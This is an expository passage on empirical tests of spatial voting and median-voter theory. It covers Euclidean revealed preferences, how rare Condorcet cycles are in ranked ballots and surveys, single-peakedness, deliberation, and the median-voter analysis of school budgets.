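*Euclidean Revealed Preferences* (Henry and Mourifié, 2011) tests the Euclidean model on voters' choices instead of their rankings. In the American elections of 2000, 2004 and 2008, many voters chose a president, a senator and a member of the House on the same day. Records of votes in Congress give the candidates' positions on two dimensions, usually interpreted as economic conservatism and social issues.

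The perpendicular bisectors for the three races divide the plane into at most seven regions, but there are eight ways to vote. So whatever the candidates' positions, there is at least one combination of votes that no Euclidean voter would cast. We can test the Euclidean model by checking whether too many people cast it.

Henry and Mourifié let the weights on the dimensions vary from voter to voter, and they assigned candidates who had never held office the positions most favourable to the model. They still rejected the model at the 99 per cent level in all three elections, even though at least three quarters of the voters chose the same party in all three races.

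Henry and Mourifié made the model compatible with the votes by adding a term for qualities unrelated to policy, such as experience or charisma. The smallest term that sufficed was about a quarter of the average squared distance between a Democrat and a Republican, and it shrank from 2000 to 2008. Policy distance therefore seems to explain much of how people voted, but not all of it. The test also assumes that voters see the candidates where their records in Congress place them. A voter who misjudged a senator's position could violate the model even if she always chose the candidate she thought was nearest.

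### Majority cycles are rare

If preferences are so untidy, one might expect majority cycles everywhere. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots:

| Ballots | Elections | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian states and cities | 328 | 100% |
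| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

The online polls look like an exception, perhaps because they are small. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. With so few ballots, two options can easily tie, and a tie can prevent a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle.

The two American exceptions are cycles. In the 2022 election for an Oakland school board seat, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. In a Minneapolis ward with roughly 10,000 voters in 2021, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15.

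Strategic voting can create a cycle in the ballots that is absent from voters' true preferences, or conceal a real one. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that the American elections showed "practical resistance to strategic voting". This makes widespread misreporting less likely, but does not show that voters ranked the candidates honestly.

Surveys avoid the problem because respondents cannot change an election result by exaggerating their preferences. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used post-election surveys from 59 countries in which people rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They found no Condorcet paradox in 212 parliamentary elections and one in 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. That paradox disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented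 groups. Of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, five (0.06 per cent) formed a cycle. If all rankings were equally common, the figure for large electorates would be almost 9 per cent.

Survey respondents have no reason to lie, but also none to think hard about their answers, and some did not rate every party. Barbaro and Kurella first treated unrated parties as the respondent's least favourite, then gave them the median rating. Cycles were equally rare under both methods.

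A more serious limitation is that the respondents compared only parties, whereas McKelvey's theorem concerns every point in a space of policies. A majority might well prefer some policy that no party offers to the Condorcet winner's programme. Ballots and party ratings cannot reveal cycles that involve such policies. The evidence therefore supports Black's conclusion for short lists of options, but it does not show how stable a majority's choice would be if anyone could propose any policy.

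### Why a rough axis is enough

The proof that single-peaked preferences exclude cycles relied on a voter who belongs to two majorities at once. By counting such voters, we can also see why a few valleys do little harm. Let b lie between a and c on the axis, and suppose that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Let A be the share of voters who prefer a to b, and C the share who prefer c to a. At least A + C − 1 of the voters belong to both groups, and all of them rank the options c, a, b. So

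(A − 1/2) + (C − 1/2) ≤ the share of voters with the ranking c, a, b.

If 5 per cent of the voters have this ranking and c beats a with 54 per cent, a can beat b with at most 51 per cent. A cycle therefore requires either many voters with the same valley or some very close majorities, as in Minneapolis.

Barbaro and Kurella's closest case is the Dutch election of 2017, in which they place the centrist party D66 between GroenLinks on the left and the conservative VVD on the right. Among 938 respondents, D66 led the VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD led GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would produce a cycle. The only ranking that helps to reverse both is GroenLinks first, VVD second and D66 last, and only 50 respondents held it. Sixteen more people with this ranking would have reversed both results, but a random sample is extremely unlikely to add sixteen of them and nobody else.

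The American political scientist Richard Niemi made the general point in 1969. He showed that cycles become less likely as more voters fit a common axis, and that in a large group the share can be well short of 100 per cent. A simple model shows why. Suppose a share s of the voters fit the axis a, b, c and are spread evenly over the four single-peaked rankings, while the rest are split evenly between the two rankings with a valley at b. Three of the four single-peaked rankings put b above a, and three put b above c. In each of these contests b can therefore expect a share of

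3s/4.

This is more than half whenever s is above two thirds. At 80 per cent, b's expected share is 60 per cent against either rival, and with a thousand voters the chance that it loses is practically zero. If s is below two thirds, b loses both contests, and there is again no cycle. Cycles remain a real possibility in a large electorate only when s is almost exactly two thirds, which makes all six rankings about equally common.

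About 80 per cent of the Dutch respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three parties. D66's leads were much smaller than the model predicts, because real voters are not spread evenly over the rankings. The model explains why cycles are rare in general, but the margins in a given election depend on which single-peaked rankings voters hold.

Voters' rough agreement on an axis seems to come from ideology. Barbaro and Kurella found that people gave lower ratings to parties further from them on the left–right scale, and that this distance accounts for about half of the variation in ratings. They emphasise a figure above 80 per cent, but it includes differences between respondents and between elections that distance does not explain. Parties usually do not lie on a single line, however, because describing the ratings took three dimensions in 49 per cent of the elections and two in another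 34 per cent.

Although cycles are rare, voters whose preferences have a valley may still gain by misreporting them. If the Dutch respondents had chosen among the three parties by the median rule, up to a fifth of them could have gained this way, depending on how the others voted.

### Does discussion help?

Discussion could bring people's preferences closer to single-peaked by leading them to see an issue in the same terms, even if they still disagree on what to do. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this idea in a 2013 article on Deliberative Polls. In these events, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads briefing materials, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. List and his co-authors measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along the same axis.

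The share rose after deliberation, especially on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated effectively. Participants did not generally agree more about which option was best, so the change was not just a by-product of growing consensus.

With three options the measure never falls below two thirds, so deliberation can only move it between two thirds and one. Participants in a Deliberative Poll also read, listen to experts and know that they will be asked again, so comparing their answers before and after cannot show that discussion itself caused the change. Cycles are already rare in large electorates, so the main benefit of deliberation may be to voters whose preferences would otherwise have valleys, which would give them a reason to misreport under the median rule.

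### Does the majority's choice win?

Even when a Condorcet winner exists, an election may not select it. In Barbaro and Kurella's surveys, the Condorcet winner became the largest party in 61 per cent of parliamentary elections under proportional representation and 82 per cent under mixed systems. The Dutch party D66, for example, was the Condorcet winner in 2010 with only 7 per cent of the vote. Coalitions often bring the Condorcet winner into government even when it is not the largest party, and under proportional representation it joined the government in 89 per cent of cases. Presidential candidates who were Condorcet winners won 79 per cent of the time.

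Ranked ballots do not guarantee that a centrist wins either if the rule eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. Todd and Volić describe the August 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in Congress, in which the Republican Nick Begich would have beaten each of his rivals head to head. He was eliminated first because he had the fewest first choices, and the Democrat Mary Peltola won. Centrists have a similar weakness under plurality rule, which counts only first choices.

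### Public spending and the median voter

Local public spending seems a better place to look for the median, because budgets are amounts of money and so already lie along a single axis, as in Black's model. From the early 1970s, economists compared towns and found that spending was higher where the median resident had a higher income, and lower where that resident paid a larger share of the tax bill. Many took this as evidence that the median voter decides the level of spending.

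Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal explained in 1979 why it is not. The typical study estimates an equation such as

log(spending) = α + β log(median income) + other terms.

If every town spent twice what its median voter wants, α would rise by log 2 and nothing else in the equation would change. Since nobody knows in advance what α should be, the equation would fit exactly as well as if every town spent what its median voter wants.

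The income of the decisive voter raises the same difficulty. Suppose three towns have median incomes of 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 dollars, and in each the resident at the 75th percentile earns 1.5 times the median. If that resident decides the budget, her income should replace the median in the equation. But log(1.5 × median income) is log 1.5 plus log(median income), so only α changes. Unless the shape of the income distribution varies between towns, the data cannot show whether the median voter or a richer one decides the budget.

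Romer and Rosenthal also described how spending could exceed the median voter's wishes even though every budget needs a majority. Suppose a school board wants as much money as possible and can make a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If the voters reject it, spending falls to a level r set by law. With Euclidean preferences and a median peak M above r, the median voter accepts anything up to

M + (M − r) = 2M − r.

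If M is 30, the board can get a budget of 50 when r is 10 and 60 when r is 0. Under this theory, a lower fallback leads to more spending, whereas under free competition between proposals the budget would be 30 in both cases. Romer and Rosenthal tested this difference using school budget referendums in Oregon, where the law fixed such fallback levels, and reported in 1982 that the results favoured the model of a budget-maximising board over the median voter model.

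In 2010, Eric Brunner and Stephen Ross tested whether the decisive voter is the one with the median income. They studied two proposals that Californians voted on in 2000 to lower the two-thirds majority required for local school bonds, one to 50 per cent and the other to 55 per cent. A voter who looks ahead should consider who would become decisive under each threshold. Brunner and Ross compared support for the two proposals in the same places, which let them remove local differences that had complicated the earlier studies. The results suggested that under majority rule the decisive voter has less than the median income.

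This is consistent with Black's theorem, which concerns the median peak rather than the median income. Brunner and Ross's result would make sense if some rich voters, who have little use for public schools, side with poor voters against higher spending. The voter with the median peak can then have a below-average income, and a study that assumes the median-income voter is decisive will identify the wrong voter even if the outcome is exactly what Black predicts.
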